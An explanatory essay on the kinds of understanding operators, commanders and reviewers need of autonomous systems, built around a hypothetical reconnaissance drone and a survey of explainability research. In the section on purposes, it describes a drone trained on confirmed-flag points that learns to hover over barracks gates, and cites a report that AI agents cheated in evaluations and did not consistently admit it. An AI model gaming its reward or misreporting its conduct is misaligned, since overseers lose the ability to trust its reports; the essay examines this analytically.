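# Kinds of Understanding a Human Operator Can Have of an AI System

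## What it means for a person to understand an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task, such as navigating open country or classifying what its cameras record, without a person directing each step. People still decide when to use the system, monitor it and take responsibility for the results, and they need to understand it to do these things well. *Understandability* is the extent to which a particular person, with a given amount of training and time, can come to understand a system. It depends on the person as much as on the machine, and it covers several kinds of knowledge. A person may have some of these without the others.

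Suppose a reconnaissance drone searches an area on its own, and its software labels each vehicle it finds as military or civilian. An operator monitors the drone on a screen. A commander decides whether to send it and whether to act on its labels. One day it labels a milk tanker as a military fuel truck, and weeks later a reviewer who had no part in the mission has to find out what went wrong.

The operator needs to know what the drone is doing now and whether the box that has just appeared on the screen deserves a second look. The commander needs to know beforehand whether the drone will do its job in this valley, in winter, with farm traffic on the roads, and how many of its flags will be wrong. The reviewer needs to know why the drone raised one particular flag, the one on the tanker. An answer to one of these questions is not much use for the others. Knowing that four flags in a hundred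 are wrong is enough for the commander to plan with, but it doesn't explain why the drone flagged the tanker. A full explanation of that flag comes too late for the operator and may not apply to the next valley.

The drone is also only one of many systems called military AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists others: Lavender, an Israeli database that scores people as possible targets; a South Korean anti-tank missile that can lock on to a target without its operator; software that forecasts when US Air Force equipment will need repair; and GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching the Pentagon's own regulations. The paper argues that critics object to "AI" in general when their objection applies to only one kind of system. Understanding also differs between systems. A clerk who doubts a GAMECHANGER result can check it by reading the regulation, while an officer who doubts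 a Lavender score has no comparable text to check.

Even the drone is only partly autonomous, since it searches by itself but its flags are advice to a person. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would not call a system autonomous merely because it detects a target and leaves the decision to a human. Puscas would instead say that the system has functions with varying degrees of autonomy.

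### Rules, networks and black boxes

Suppose engineers had written the drone's sorting rule by hand: flag a vehicle as military if it is more than seven metres long and has no bright markings. Anyone could read that rule, so the reviewer would quickly see why it flagged a milk tanker whose markings were covered in mud, and could say which words to change.

A neural network contains no such sentence. The picture goes in as a grid of numbers that record how bright each point is. The network consists of layers of small units, and each unit computes something like max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the numbers coming in, the w's are stored numbers called weights, and b is a constant. Each layer's results feed the next, and the last layer outputs two numbers, a score for "military" and a score for "civilian". A training program, not a person, set the weights. It ran through many pictures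 that people had labelled, compared the network's answer with each label, and adjusted the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

Training produces a network that may have millions of weights, with no entry for "gun barrel" that an engineer could look up. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) says that tracing how an input leads to an output can be "functionally impossible".

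When people call a system a black box, they usually mean that they can study it only through its inputs and outputs. The phrase is a little misleading, because nothing in the network is hidden. Mihály Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, points out that engineers can easily examine every part of a trained model, and even print out all its weights, without understanding it any better. He therefore prefers the term "epistemic opacity", which describes the problem as a limit on what people know about the machine.

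Some systems really are opaque, though, and for different reasons. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) follows the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in separating systems that are too complex for any human to grasp from proprietary ones, which their makers may understand perfectly well. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, adds the literacy gap, where the knowledge exists but the person who needs it does not have it. The drone may present all three obstacles at once. The manufacturer may refuse to show the reviewer its training records, the commander may lack the mathematics to follow them, and the network may be too complex for either of them to understand. Identifying the obstacle matters because a contract can secure access to the records and an expert adviser can help the commander, but neither makes the network's weights understandable.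 *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly argues that opacity can lie in the user as well as the system, so a machine that is understandable in principle may stay opaque in practice.

Kroll (2018), by contrast, argued in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. Whether that is right seems to depend on what one wants to understand. People can learn what the drone is for, which pictures it was trained on and how it did in trials, which answers most of the commander's questions. Kroll's argument is less reassuring for the reviewer, who needs to know why these weights led the drone to classify this tanker as a fuel truck.

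### Five words for different things

Writers on the subject use several similar-sounding terms. *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI* reports that researchers have no agreed definitions for these terms and often define one in terms of another. The definitions below distinguish them.

| Word | Meaning | In the case of the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | How far a given person, with given training and time, can come to understand the system | A week's course teaches the operator the drone's weak spots, but not how its software works |
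| Predictability | How well people can foresee the system's behaviour, whether or not anyone knows the reasons for it | The operator expects a false flag whenever a tractor passes at dusk |
| Transparency | The availability of information about the system, which may or may not produce understanding | The manufacturer hands over its test results |
| Interpretability | How far a person can follow the model's own workings | An engineer finds the units in the network that respond to long cylinders |
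| Explainability | How far someone can give reasons for the system's outputs in a form a person can use | The screen highlights the part of the tanker that raised the "military" score |

Other sources use "explainability" and "interpretability" in different ways. Puscas, for example, associates explainability with a system's internal logic and interpretability with outputs that a human can understand, which is nearly the reverse of the table.

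The South Korean missile shows how transparency can fail to produce understanding. According to its publicity, it was trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, depending on the frame rate, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon. The conversion is not much of a guide, since 800,000 well-chosen stills could hold far more variety than a few hours of footage, as they partly concede. But the original figure is hardly more useful, because a commander who has read it still does not know whether the missile can tell a tank from a combine harvester.

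Predictability can be more completely separate from understanding, as Wood (2026) illustrates with dogs in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. Nobody can see into a dog's mind, yet handlers train dogs for complicated work and learn to sense when one is about to misbehave. Wood remarks that an owner may trust a pet more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows far more about why dogs behave as they do. The drone's operator could be in the same position as the dog's owner after two months of watching tractors at dusk.

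The dog example supports a more limited claim than it might seem to, however. Wood concedes in a footnote that familiarity may not translate directly into predictability, and that owners are not always the better predictors. People can foresee behaviour without knowing the reasons for it, but they can also wrongly believe that they foresee it. A pattern that an operator has learned also may not hold in a new setting. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, Marijan (2025) imagines a reconnaissance system that has performed well in Ukraine and is then used in a desert. An operator who knew only *that* the drone errs at dusk, and not *why*, could not say whether it would also do so in the desert.

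Conversely, people can understand a system and still be unable to predict it. Suppose the drone follows a single search rule, which is to fly to the nearest vehicle it has not yet examined. The operator fully understands the rule and can explain every turn the drone makes, but cannot predict where it will be in an hour, because that depends on where a few dozen drivers decide to go. Wood grants that even wholly deterministic systems, which always do the same thing in the same circumstances, are unpredictable to some degree. The commander can reduce this uncertainty by limiting the area and hours of the search, without learning anything more about the software. A trained network adds a second uncertainty, because even someone who knew exactly which vehicles would pass might not know how the drone would flag them.

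Understanding a system also depends on what a person is trying to predict. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, observe that learned systems make errors that look nonsensical to a person but are predictable given the statistical way the systems work. Even so, people may not be able to predict a particular error. A commander can use an error rate for planning, but an operator has to judge whether the specific flag on the screen is correct.

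Outside the literature, people tend not to separate understanding from prediction. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports an exercise in which 20 online workers said what "understanding an AI system" meant to them. Most brought up prediction unprompted. This is weak evidence, but it fits the way people talk about cars and colleagues.

### Where the question came from

Researchers first took up the problem with programs that ran on readable rules. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised physicians on infections and their treatment. If a physician asked *Why*, it displayed the rule that had led it to request a particular fact. If the physician asked *How*, it displayed the steps behind a conclusion. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) counts MYCIN among the first programs to offer explanations. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*,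 Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that experts and novices alike would more readily accept such a program if it could explain its actions. Darlington cites a study that gives this view some support, in which explanation was users' most important requirement for medical advice systems.

People could read a rule without understanding it. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, once labelled a printout of its rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later he thought the label was wrong, because the printout held representations of what certain doctors knew. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* he argued that the rules rested on models of disease that the program did not contain, and that only those models could justify them. For example, a rule against giving tetracycline to small children is easy to read, but it doesn't mention that the drug discolours growing teeth. Similarly,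 the hand-written rule for the drone sets a limit of seven metres, but a reviewer who wants to know why seven will have to ask the engineer. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a long review of this history, adds that many early expert systems never delivered the benefits their builders hoped for.

In aviation, engineers knew the rules of an autopilot, but pilots had to keep up with it in flight. An autopilot working exactly as designed could still surprise a pilot whose mental model of it (the working picture a person uses to guess what a system will do) had fallen behind. Puscas distinguishes automation, which is generally deterministic and predictable, from autonomy, which is less so, and notes that the vast majority of the research concerns automation. Puscas still thinks the lessons apply to autonomy, because operators often cannot tell the two apart. They probably apply only in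 part, because a puzzled pilot could consult the autopilot's manual, but no manual explains a neural network's few million weights.

By the time people were asking this question about weapons, learned systems had replaced most of the readable ones. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme on explainable AI, which ORF's *Managing Expectations* describes as a new name for an old idea. From 2017 a group of government experts met formally in Geneva, under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, to discuss autonomous weapons. Campaigners there closely linked understanding a system to being able to predict it. Article 36, a group that works for limits on such weapons, argued in a podcast that without a sufficient understanding of a system "we will lose predictability". The example of the drone that moves to the desert is a reason to take this claim seriously,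 though the dog example gives reason to doubt that it holds in general.

### Holland Michel's pair, and how states use the words

Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) presented predictability and understandability together for the Geneva experts, and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published it while they were in session. Its summary describes the common demand that AI do what people expect of it, and do so for intelligible reasons. A drone could meet either requirement without meeting the other. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, said that after years of debate there was still "significant ambiguity" about what the two terms meant, and about how anyone could measure or enforce a suitable level of either. Holland Michel proposed remedies including a common vocabulary and standard measures for grading systems on both.

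Marijan explains that Holland Michel prefers "understandability" to "explainability" because it covers the person's capacity to understand as well as the technical side, and because it does not suggest that the machine is an agent. Holland Michel also distinguishes technical predictability, which is whether a system performs as its testing or training data would lead one to expect, from operational predictability, which is whether the people using it can anticipate what it will do. Holland Michel concludes that responsible military use needs systems that are both highly understandable and highly predictable.

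Governments have mostly talked about transparency instead, and Marijan shows that they mean different things by it. Some mean disclosing to other states how they test their systems and how the systems function, which Marijan calls external transparency, while others mean that their own commanders understand the systems and can step in when something goes wrong, which Marijan calls internal transparency. The United States has used the word both ways. In its 2023 political declaration on military AI, which 54 states had endorsed when Marijan wrote, it calls for methods and data that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". At Geneva in March 2024, its delegation praised the talks as a forum for promoting transparency, which Marijan takes in the broader, political sense of openness between states.

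The difference determines what the reviewer of the milk tanker case can see. Under the declaration, an investigator from the drone's own defence ministry could ask for the training records and test results, but an outside investigator could not. A state could refuse every outside request and still call its drone transparent.

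## Ways of dividing understanding into kinds

If the defence ministry gave an outside investigator every file it held on the milk tanker, the investigator would still have to decide whether to look for the drone's specification, its trial results, its flight log or the numbers inside its network. Each gives a different kind of understanding, and researchers have sorted these kinds in several ways. Some sort them by what a person understands about the machine, and others by what the person can then do. Others start from how readable the machine is, or from who needs the understanding and why.

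### What there is to understand

One of the older divisions comes from research on trust in automation, where Lee and Moray in 1992 named three things an operator's trust can rest on. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and so whether they intended a particular use.

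The commander knows something about the drone's performance from its error rate of four flags in a hundred. The commander also knows something about its process from a briefing that the software uses only camera pictures and ignores radio traffic. The specification gives the software's purpose, which is to point out vehicles for a person to check. Launching strikes on unchecked flags would fall outside that purpose even if the error rate stayed the same.

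People who know only one of these tend to infer the others. They conclude from a good record that the method is sound, and they guess at the method from the designers' aims. Trust based on only one of them can also collapse quickly. The division is a good guide to what the commander should be told, but it does not help anyone check whether the commander has understood it.

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, drew up a longer list for robots while working at the US Air Force's research office. Lyons thinks users need four pictures of a robot, which he calls models:

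- The intentional model covers why people built it and how it will generally behave towards humans, including whether it might ever override an order.
- The task model covers its current goal, its progress and how reliable it is at the job in hand.
- The analytical model covers the principles by which it reaches decisions.
- The environment model covers what it has registered of the terrain, the weather, any hostile forces and the time available.

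Lyons gives the example of a rescue robot that hovers in one spot for a long time. A user who knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but a user who thinks it is on its way back to base will suspect a fault. The drone's operator would face the same puzzle if the drone started circling a farm. In another example, enemy activity forces a robot to fly higher, where its sensors work less well, and a user who knows this can trust its reports less.

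The drone can warn that its cameras do worse at altitude only if somebody measured the effect and built in the warning, though Lyons writes as if the robot would be aware of such limits. In a valley unlike any in the trials, there may be no warning, and the operator could easily assume that the cameras are working well. Lyons acknowledges that few studies had examined whether transparency improves how well people and robots perform together.

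Lyons's list also includes information about the human, namely who is responsible for which tasks and what the robot has detected about the user's workload or fatigue. If the drone's software takes on more of the work whenever it detects that the operator is overloaded, the operator needs to know it does this. Otherwise the drone's behavior will seem to change for no reason.

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) borrows a scheme that David Marr developed for explaining vision and other mental processes. Some notation helps to separate the scheme's four questions. Let *f* be the rule that takes the drone from an input state (the grid of numbers from its camera) to an output state (the scores for "military" and "civilian").

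- *What* is the system doing? The answer describes *f*: this picture produces these scores.
- *Why* does it do that? The answer identifies a regularity in the world, *f′*, which *f* tracks, such as a link between a vehicle's shape and its use.
- *How* does it do it? The answer gives the intermediate steps, s₁, s₂ and so on, between input and output.
- *Where* does it do it? The answer names the physical parts that carry out those steps.

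Zednik illustrates the gap between "what" and "why" with a well-known story that is probably apocryphal. A network correctly sorted photographs of tanks into friendly and enemy. But the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network was sorting the pictures by weather. Anyone who inferred from its accuracy that its process was sound would have been wrong. Zednik thinks a heatmap, which marks the parts of a picture that most affected the output, would probably have highlighted the clouds.

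Zednik says that people can answer "what" and "why" by "looking out" at the environment in which the system learned and works, while "how" and "where" require looking inside the system. He assigns "what" to operators, "why" to the people who act on the outputs or examine the system, and "how" and "where" mainly to its developers. This division fits his main example, a bank's loan software, where the operator is a teller who types in an applicant's details. It fits the drone less well, because the drone's operator has to judge whether a flag deserves a second look, and knowing what in the picture raised the score helps with that judgment.

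"Why" also means different things to different writers. Lyons uses it to ask why people built the robot, while Zednik uses it to ask what in the world the system's behaviour corresponds to. The reviewer of the tanker case wants to know why the drone produced one particular output. Zednik's kind of answer works best when the output is correct. For example, he explains that a network reads a handwritten digit as a 2 because the image depicts a 2. That kind of explanation doesn't work for the drone, which flagged a milk tanker as a fuel truck, so the reviewer has to find out which feature of the tanker caused the error.

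Within any of these subjects, it also matters whether a person has been given only a fact or also its connection to other facts. *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021) classifies AI systems by this difference. A system that discloses nothing is incomprehensible. If a rescue robot announces that it will search the kitchen, it becomes interpretable, because its human partner can guess at the reason. If it adds that its sensors show two people trapped there, it becomes understandable.

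A person who is told only what a system is doing may guess the wrong reason for it. In another of their examples, a robot reports that it will save all the children first. Its partner might conclude that the area contains many children, when the robot is following a norm that treats children as the most vulnerable. Similarly, if the drone reports only that it is circling a farm, the operator may assume that it has found something.

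Verhagen and colleagues argue that an announcement without reasons is enough for people to overrule or direct a robot, but that people need the reasons to dispute its decisions, trace their causes or predict what it will do. If this means that nobody can predict without reasons, it is too strong, as Wood's dog owners show. The scheme also assumes that the robot's stated reason is accurate. A drone could flag something and display a clear, plausible reason unrelated to how its network produced the flag.

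### What a person can do

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, focus on the person rather than the machine. They describe understanding in terms of abilities, partly because researchers can observe and test them, and group the relevant abilities into six clusters.

*Recognizing* means knowing what a piece of information stands for. An operator who has learned that a red box means "military" can follow every flag while knowing nothing else about the drone. *Assessing* means judging accurately when something about the system is inadequate or too risky. An operator who can read a dairy's name on the side of a tanker can tell that the red box is wrong using only ordinary knowledge of trucks, but may have had no idea that the drone would make this mistake.

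Anticipating the mistake would be *predicting*, or estimating what the system will do with a given input. Speith and colleagues note that people can learn to predict just by watching inputs and outputs, although accurate prediction often requires some insight into what happens in between.

*Intervening* means acting on the system to get a desired result, so it requires reasoning backwards from the result to the change that would produce it. The operator might send the drone round to the cleaner side of the tanker, while an engineer might retrain the network on pictures of dirty tankers. An enemy could also intervene by painting a dairy's name on a fuel truck.

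*Explaining*, unlike intervening, requires a person to put causes or workings into words. A partial explanation of the tanker flag might mention only the mud on the markings, while a complete one would describe all the components involved and how they interacted.

*Designing* is the most demanding kind of understanding. It means being able to specify a system's components, how they fit together and how they produce acceptable results. Speith and colleagues say that training a deep neural network does not qualify, because designing requires specifying how the system functions. By this standard, even the drone's manufacturer does not understand the drone in this way.

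They arrange the clusters in a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining side by side. The order is only a tendency. An engineer who doesn't know what a military fuel truck looks like may be able to explain how the network processes a picture but be unable to assess a flag. They also don't think everyone should aim for the top. The hiring software in their main example has to satisfy several people, and a rejected applicant who wants to know whether the decision was fair needs to be able to assess it but doesn't need to be able to build replacement software.

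One objection is that someone could have one of these abilities and understand nothing. For example, an operator might memorise the manufacturer's table of when the drone raises a flag, with entries such as a false flag for a tractor at dusk and no flag for a bus at noon. The operator would predict the drone's behaviour correctly every time, but only by reciting the table.

Speith and colleagues reply that parroting an explanation does not really count as explaining, and that a lucky guess is not a prediction. They propose that researchers ask people to reformulate an explanation, or to predict the system's behaviour in a range of altered cases, and they would not accept people's own reports of how well they understand. Testing a range of cases makes it unlikely that someone passes by luck. The drone has only two labels, so someone tossing a coin will be right half the time, but the chance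 of getting ten cases in a row right is (1/2)¹⁰, about one in a thousand.

The reply works less well against the memorised table. The operator who learned it is not guessing, and Speith and colleagues themselves accept that people can learn to predict a system without knowing how it works. Altered cases will expose the problem only if the table doesn't cover them. A tester could ask about a tractor at dusk in snow, or one with its headlights off. An operator who gets these right has learned something more general than the table, though perhaps still not the cause of the false flags.

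Speith and colleagues concede that, on a more demanding philosophical account, abilities are only fallible evidence of understanding. They say they wanted a concept researchers could use, not a definition of what understanding ultimately is. Such a concept seems good enough for the drone case. If the operator's job is to expect false flags in one familiar valley, the memorised table may be sufficient, whether or not it amounts to understanding. But knowing the table would be a poor reason to send the same operator to the desert.

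They also answer Krishnan, who argued in 2020 that researchers should stop trying to define such terms and work directly on the goals behind them, such as fairness. They reply that different goals often depend on the same ability, so naming that ability is useful. For instance, being able to tell when a flag is wrong helps protect the tanker's driver and keeps the commander from wasting a patrol.

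### How readable the model is

How fully anyone can explain an output depends partly on the model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes several properties people mean when they call a model interpretable.

One is that a person can step through the whole model, working out the answer from the input and the stored numbers in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. The hand-written rule about seven metres and bright markings easily meets this standard, but a network with millions of weights does not. Lipton adds that the size of a model can differ greatly from the length of any one calculation. Suppose the drone used a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, that was ten questions deep. The tree could have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, end points, too many for anyone to keep in mind, but the reviewer could still follow the tanker's path through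 it by answering ten questions.

A person may also be able to divide a model into parts that each have a plain meaning, which Lipton calls decomposability. He warns that these meanings can be unstable. In a model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age. Similarly, a vehicle's length might count towards "military" in one version of the drone's software and against it in another that also recorded the number of axles.

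Lipton distinguishes both properties from understanding the training procedure. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that there was no such guarantee for deep learning on new problems.

When people cannot read a model directly, they can try to explain its outputs afterwards with words, images or similar cases. The drone's manufacturer might show the reviewer the three training pictures that the network represented as most similar to the tanker, all of them fuel trucks. This would be useful but would not establish which part of the tanker's picture mattered. Lipton observes that people are in much the same position with one another, since nobody can step through the workings of a colleague's brain, but we still find colleagues' explanations informative.

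Lipton mainly disputes the assumption that some types of model are inherently readable and neural networks are not. He argues that an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact network. So replacing the drone's network with rules may not solve the reviewer's problem. The reviewer could read each of forty thousand rules and still not find out how they combined to flag the tanker.

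### Who needs it, and for what

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) identifies five groups with an interest in understanding a system: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. It collects more than 100 publications that say explanations can give these groups what they want, such as usable or fair systems. Some of the publications tested this claim, but most only asserted it.

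Kinds of understanding also differ in when they are needed. In *Interpretability requirements*, a guide on the University of York's website, Ward contrasts a project that has to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one that cannot permit any accident. For the second, predicting the system's behaviour may matter more. Both needs can arise with the same drone, but a heatmap of the tanker picture would help much more with explaining an accident than with predicting behaviour.

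*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) sets out what an organisation should write down when it requires someone to understand a system. The organisation should record why it has the requirement, who must meet it, what they must understand, in what scope and depth, what help they may use, any evidence that they have met the requirement, and what resources are available. It should also record when the requirement needs revising and who may revise it.

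For the drone's operator, such a requirement might read as follows. To prevent unsafe use, the operator must know how light and weather affect the flags well enough to name the limit that applies, but need not be able to explain the network. The operator may consult the approved manual. As evidence of this understanding, the operator watches a recorded flight in unfamiliar weather, identifies the relevant limit and explains why the decision should go to the commander. The assessor agrees the criteria beforehand. The training lasts two days. The operator repeats the exercise after every software update, and only the head of training can change the requirement.

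This is much more precise than saying that operators must "sufficiently understand" the drone. The clause about the manual, for example, matters a lot because an operator who needs ten minutes with a manual to find the right limit may be no use when a flag appears and the vehicle is about to drive into a tunnel.

Zhu and colleagues give four reasons for wanting people to understand AI: understanding helps them decide what to pursue, helps them act effectively, lets groups govern their shared choices, and is worth having for its own sake. Almost everything the drone's crew needs to understand falls under effective action. A parliament debating whether the army should fly such drones needs understanding for collective governance, and it may need to know more about who is accountable for mistakes than about the drone's cameras. Zhu and colleagues apply their approach to two hypothetical cases,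 so there is no evidence yet that writing requirements this way improves anyone's understanding.

### A grid for the drone

These schemes can be combined because they classify different things. In the grid below, each row is something a person might understand about the drone, and each column is a person who might need to understand it. Each cell gives the ability that person needs, in Speith and colleagues' terms.

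| | Operator | Commander | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the drone is for | Recognizing: knows that a red box is a prompt to look, not an order to shoot | Assessing: refuses a request to launch strikes on unchecked flags | Assessing: judges whether the tanker mission was a proper use of the drone |
| What it can and cannot do | Assessing: doubts flags that appear at dusk | Predicting: expects more false flags in a valley full of farm traffic | Predicting: estimates, before the army uses the drone, how it will do in snow |
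| What it is doing now and will do next | Predicting: expects it to fly to the nearest vehicle it has not examined | Intervening: limits the area and hours of the search | Explaining: works out from the log why it was over that road |
| Why it gave a particular output | Assessing: sees that the highlighted "fuel tank" belongs to a dairy | Assessing: decides whether the reason for a flag is good enough to act on | Explaining: shows that the mud on the markings led to the flag |

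The four rows are the kinds of understanding people most need to tell apart. Purpose comes directly from Lee and Moray's division and from Lyons's intentional model. Lee and Moray's category of performance needs two rows because it includes both the drone's past record and its current operation. The commander can study the record before take-off, but the drone's current activity changes from minute to minute. Someone can know either one without the other. For example, an operator on a first shift might follow every turn on the screen without knowing the error rate. Researchers who study pilots and other operators use the term situation awareness for understanding the current situation and what is about to happen.

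Process also covers both how the network works in general and why it produced one particular output. The grid keeps only the second, because that is what the reviewer has to explain about the tanker. Lipton's distinctions matter most in this row, because the reviewer's chances of explaining the flag depend heavily on whether the software is a short rule or a vast network.

The grid has no column for engineers, who need to know how the network works to repair it and are probably the only people who need to be able to design one. Engineers are also the main people who need to ask Zednik's question about where a computation happens, although a reviewer may have to ask it after a crash, when someone has to find the component that stored the last pictures.

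It also omits the driver of the milk tanker, who is one of the people Langer and colleagues call affected parties. The driver has an interest in knowing why the drone raised the flag, and even more in knowing how to avoid another one. Washing the truck might be enough, but somebody would have to tell the driver that the markings matter.

A cell also doesn't specify how well or how quickly a person must perform, or with what help, so an organisation would still need a written requirement of the kind that Zhu and colleagues describe. The grid treats the three people separately, though they have to work together. Zhu and colleagues say that a group understands something collectively when its members can find and combine what each of them knows. For example, an operator may know about the problem with tractors at dusk while the commander, who has never heard of it, schedules every flight for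 the evening.

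## Knowing what the system is for and what it pursues

According to its specification, the drone points out vehicles for a person to check. That looks like a full answer to the question of what it is for, but people use the word "purpose" for three different things, and the specification covers only the first:

- The *intended use* is what the designers built the system to do.
- The *assignment* is the task someone gives it on a particular occasion.
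- The *pursued objective* is the result that its behaviour in fact serves.

"Pursued" describes a pattern in behaviour. A thermostat pursues a temperature in this sense, and nobody has to suppose that it wants anything.

A system's intended use and its assignment differ whenever someone gives it a new job. After a flood, the commander might send the drone to look for stranded cars. It might do this well, but the manufacturer never tested it on half-submerged vehicles. The commander knows about the mismatch, though, and can ask the manufacturer about it.

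A gap between the assignment and the pursued objective is harder to notice, because nobody writes the pursued objective down. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the drone's search rule (fly to the nearest vehicle it has not yet examined) with one learned in training. In thousands of simulated flights, the drone gets a point each time a person confirms one of its flags. The designers choose this score because a confirmed flag is usually a useful find. The drone gets twelve points an hour over a barracks gate, where army trucks come and go in plain view, but only two over woodland, where a few trucks stand under nets and the operator often can't see well enough to confirm a flag. Training therefore favours a rule that keeps the drone near gates.

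The commander now orders a search of the whole valley, and the drone spends most of the flight above the barracks. Its error rate improves, because flags over the gate are rarely wrong. A commander who looked only at that rate would conclude the new version was better.

A reviewer who learned how the designers awarded points might guess what had happened, but the scoring rule isn't the objective the drone pursues either. Training could have produced a drone that lingers wherever many trucks gather, or one that lingers over any large paved area, because the simulated gates all had large paved areas. Both would have scored equally well in the simulator, but only the second would linger over an empty supermarket car park.

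### Documents, and whose purposes they leave out

People usually learn what a system is for from a manual, a course or an order. *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development*, a training tool made with the defence laboratory Dstl, quotes British defence policy as saying that staff may need to know "a system's purposes and correct environment for use", including when they should not use it. A line in the manual about floods would have answered the commander's question. Documents are good evidence of the intended use, and orders are good evidence of the assignment, but they offer only clues, such as the scoring rule, to the objective the system pursues.

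Documents may also omit whose interests a system serves. A study of home automation suggests that people care about this a great deal. For *Breaching the Future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) held two workshops with 32 people in all. They showed slides about Donald, whose house runs itself, first in a version where everything works and then in one where much goes wrong. In one scenario, the house sends Donald's old car away for recycling and replaces it without asking him. One participant wanted to know who was behind the decision and whether their motive was to serve Donald or to sell cars. Another imagined a house that orders a spare part for a broken washing machine from a supplier whose parts wear out quickly. The owner would know why the house had ordered a part but not whether the choice of supplier benefited him or the manufacturer.

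Participants were much less curious about how a system works than about its "agenda" and the "business model" behind it. One pointed out that people live in houses without knowing how a gas boiler works. Nilsson and colleagues conclude that a system should make its motives clear as it acts, because an explanation does little to reassure people after the car has gone.

This is weak evidence about people in general. Twenty of the participants were university staff who came for free pizza, and the other twelve were visitors to a technology festival who were interested in the topic. The researchers did not count how many people held each view. The participants were also discussing a fictional house, and someone whose own heating had just failed might care more about the boiler. But the question about interests also applies to the drone. If the army pays the manufacturer for each confirmed flag,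 the manufacturer has a reason to keep the scoring rule that sends the drone to the barracks.

A system could also state its own purpose. The drone's screen might read "searching the valley", but if the software copies that message from the assignment, the screen will still show it while the drone hovers over the gate. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools, can describe their conduct in more detail, but their descriptions are not dependable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, in the institute's cybersecurity tests, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they said it was wrong less than half the time.

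### Reading a goal from movement

An operator who doubts the message on the screen can watch where the drone goes. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes two properties of motion that make this easier. *Legible* motion lets an observer quickly and confidently infer the correct goal, while *predictable* motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

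Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found that predictability and legibility can conflict. Suppose the drone flies straight towards the eastern of two neighbouring farms at the far end of the valley. An operator who knows the destination will find this path predictable. One who doesn't will be unsure where the drone is going until the last minute, because a straight flight to the western farm would look almost the same. If the drone swung out to the east first, the second operator could identify the goal much sooner, but the first would wonder why it was taking a detour.

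Dragan and Srinivasa model the observer's inference with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability of a goal given the path so far. It is proportional to the probability of that path if the drone had that goal, multiplied by the probability the operator gave the goal beforehand. Suppose the operator initially gives each of the two farms a probability of 0.5, and the path so far has probability 0.6 if the drone is going to the eastern farm and 0.2 if it is going to the western one. The products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 0.4, gives 75% for the eastern farm and 25% for the western.

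The path probabilities rest on the assumption that people expect efficient movement, so a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises. If cost is simply distance, each extra unit makes a path about 2.7 times less probable, so a swing to the east quickly makes the western farm a less probable goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested these ideas on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earned a higher score for a correct answer the earlier they gave it. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Other participants rated how well each movement matched their expectations, and rated the predictable movements 0.8 points higher on a seven-point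 scale. Both effects were small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

In HERB's case, the predictable path also didn't match people's expectations any better. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. So the inference depends on the observer knowing what is efficient for this machine. An operator who doesn't know that the drone avoids flying into low sun could easily mistake an evening detour for a change of destination.

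In a further experiment with the dot, exaggerating its movement made its goal easier to guess, but beyond a certain point more exaggeration didn't help. People who saw the first half of the most exaggerated path were more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object.

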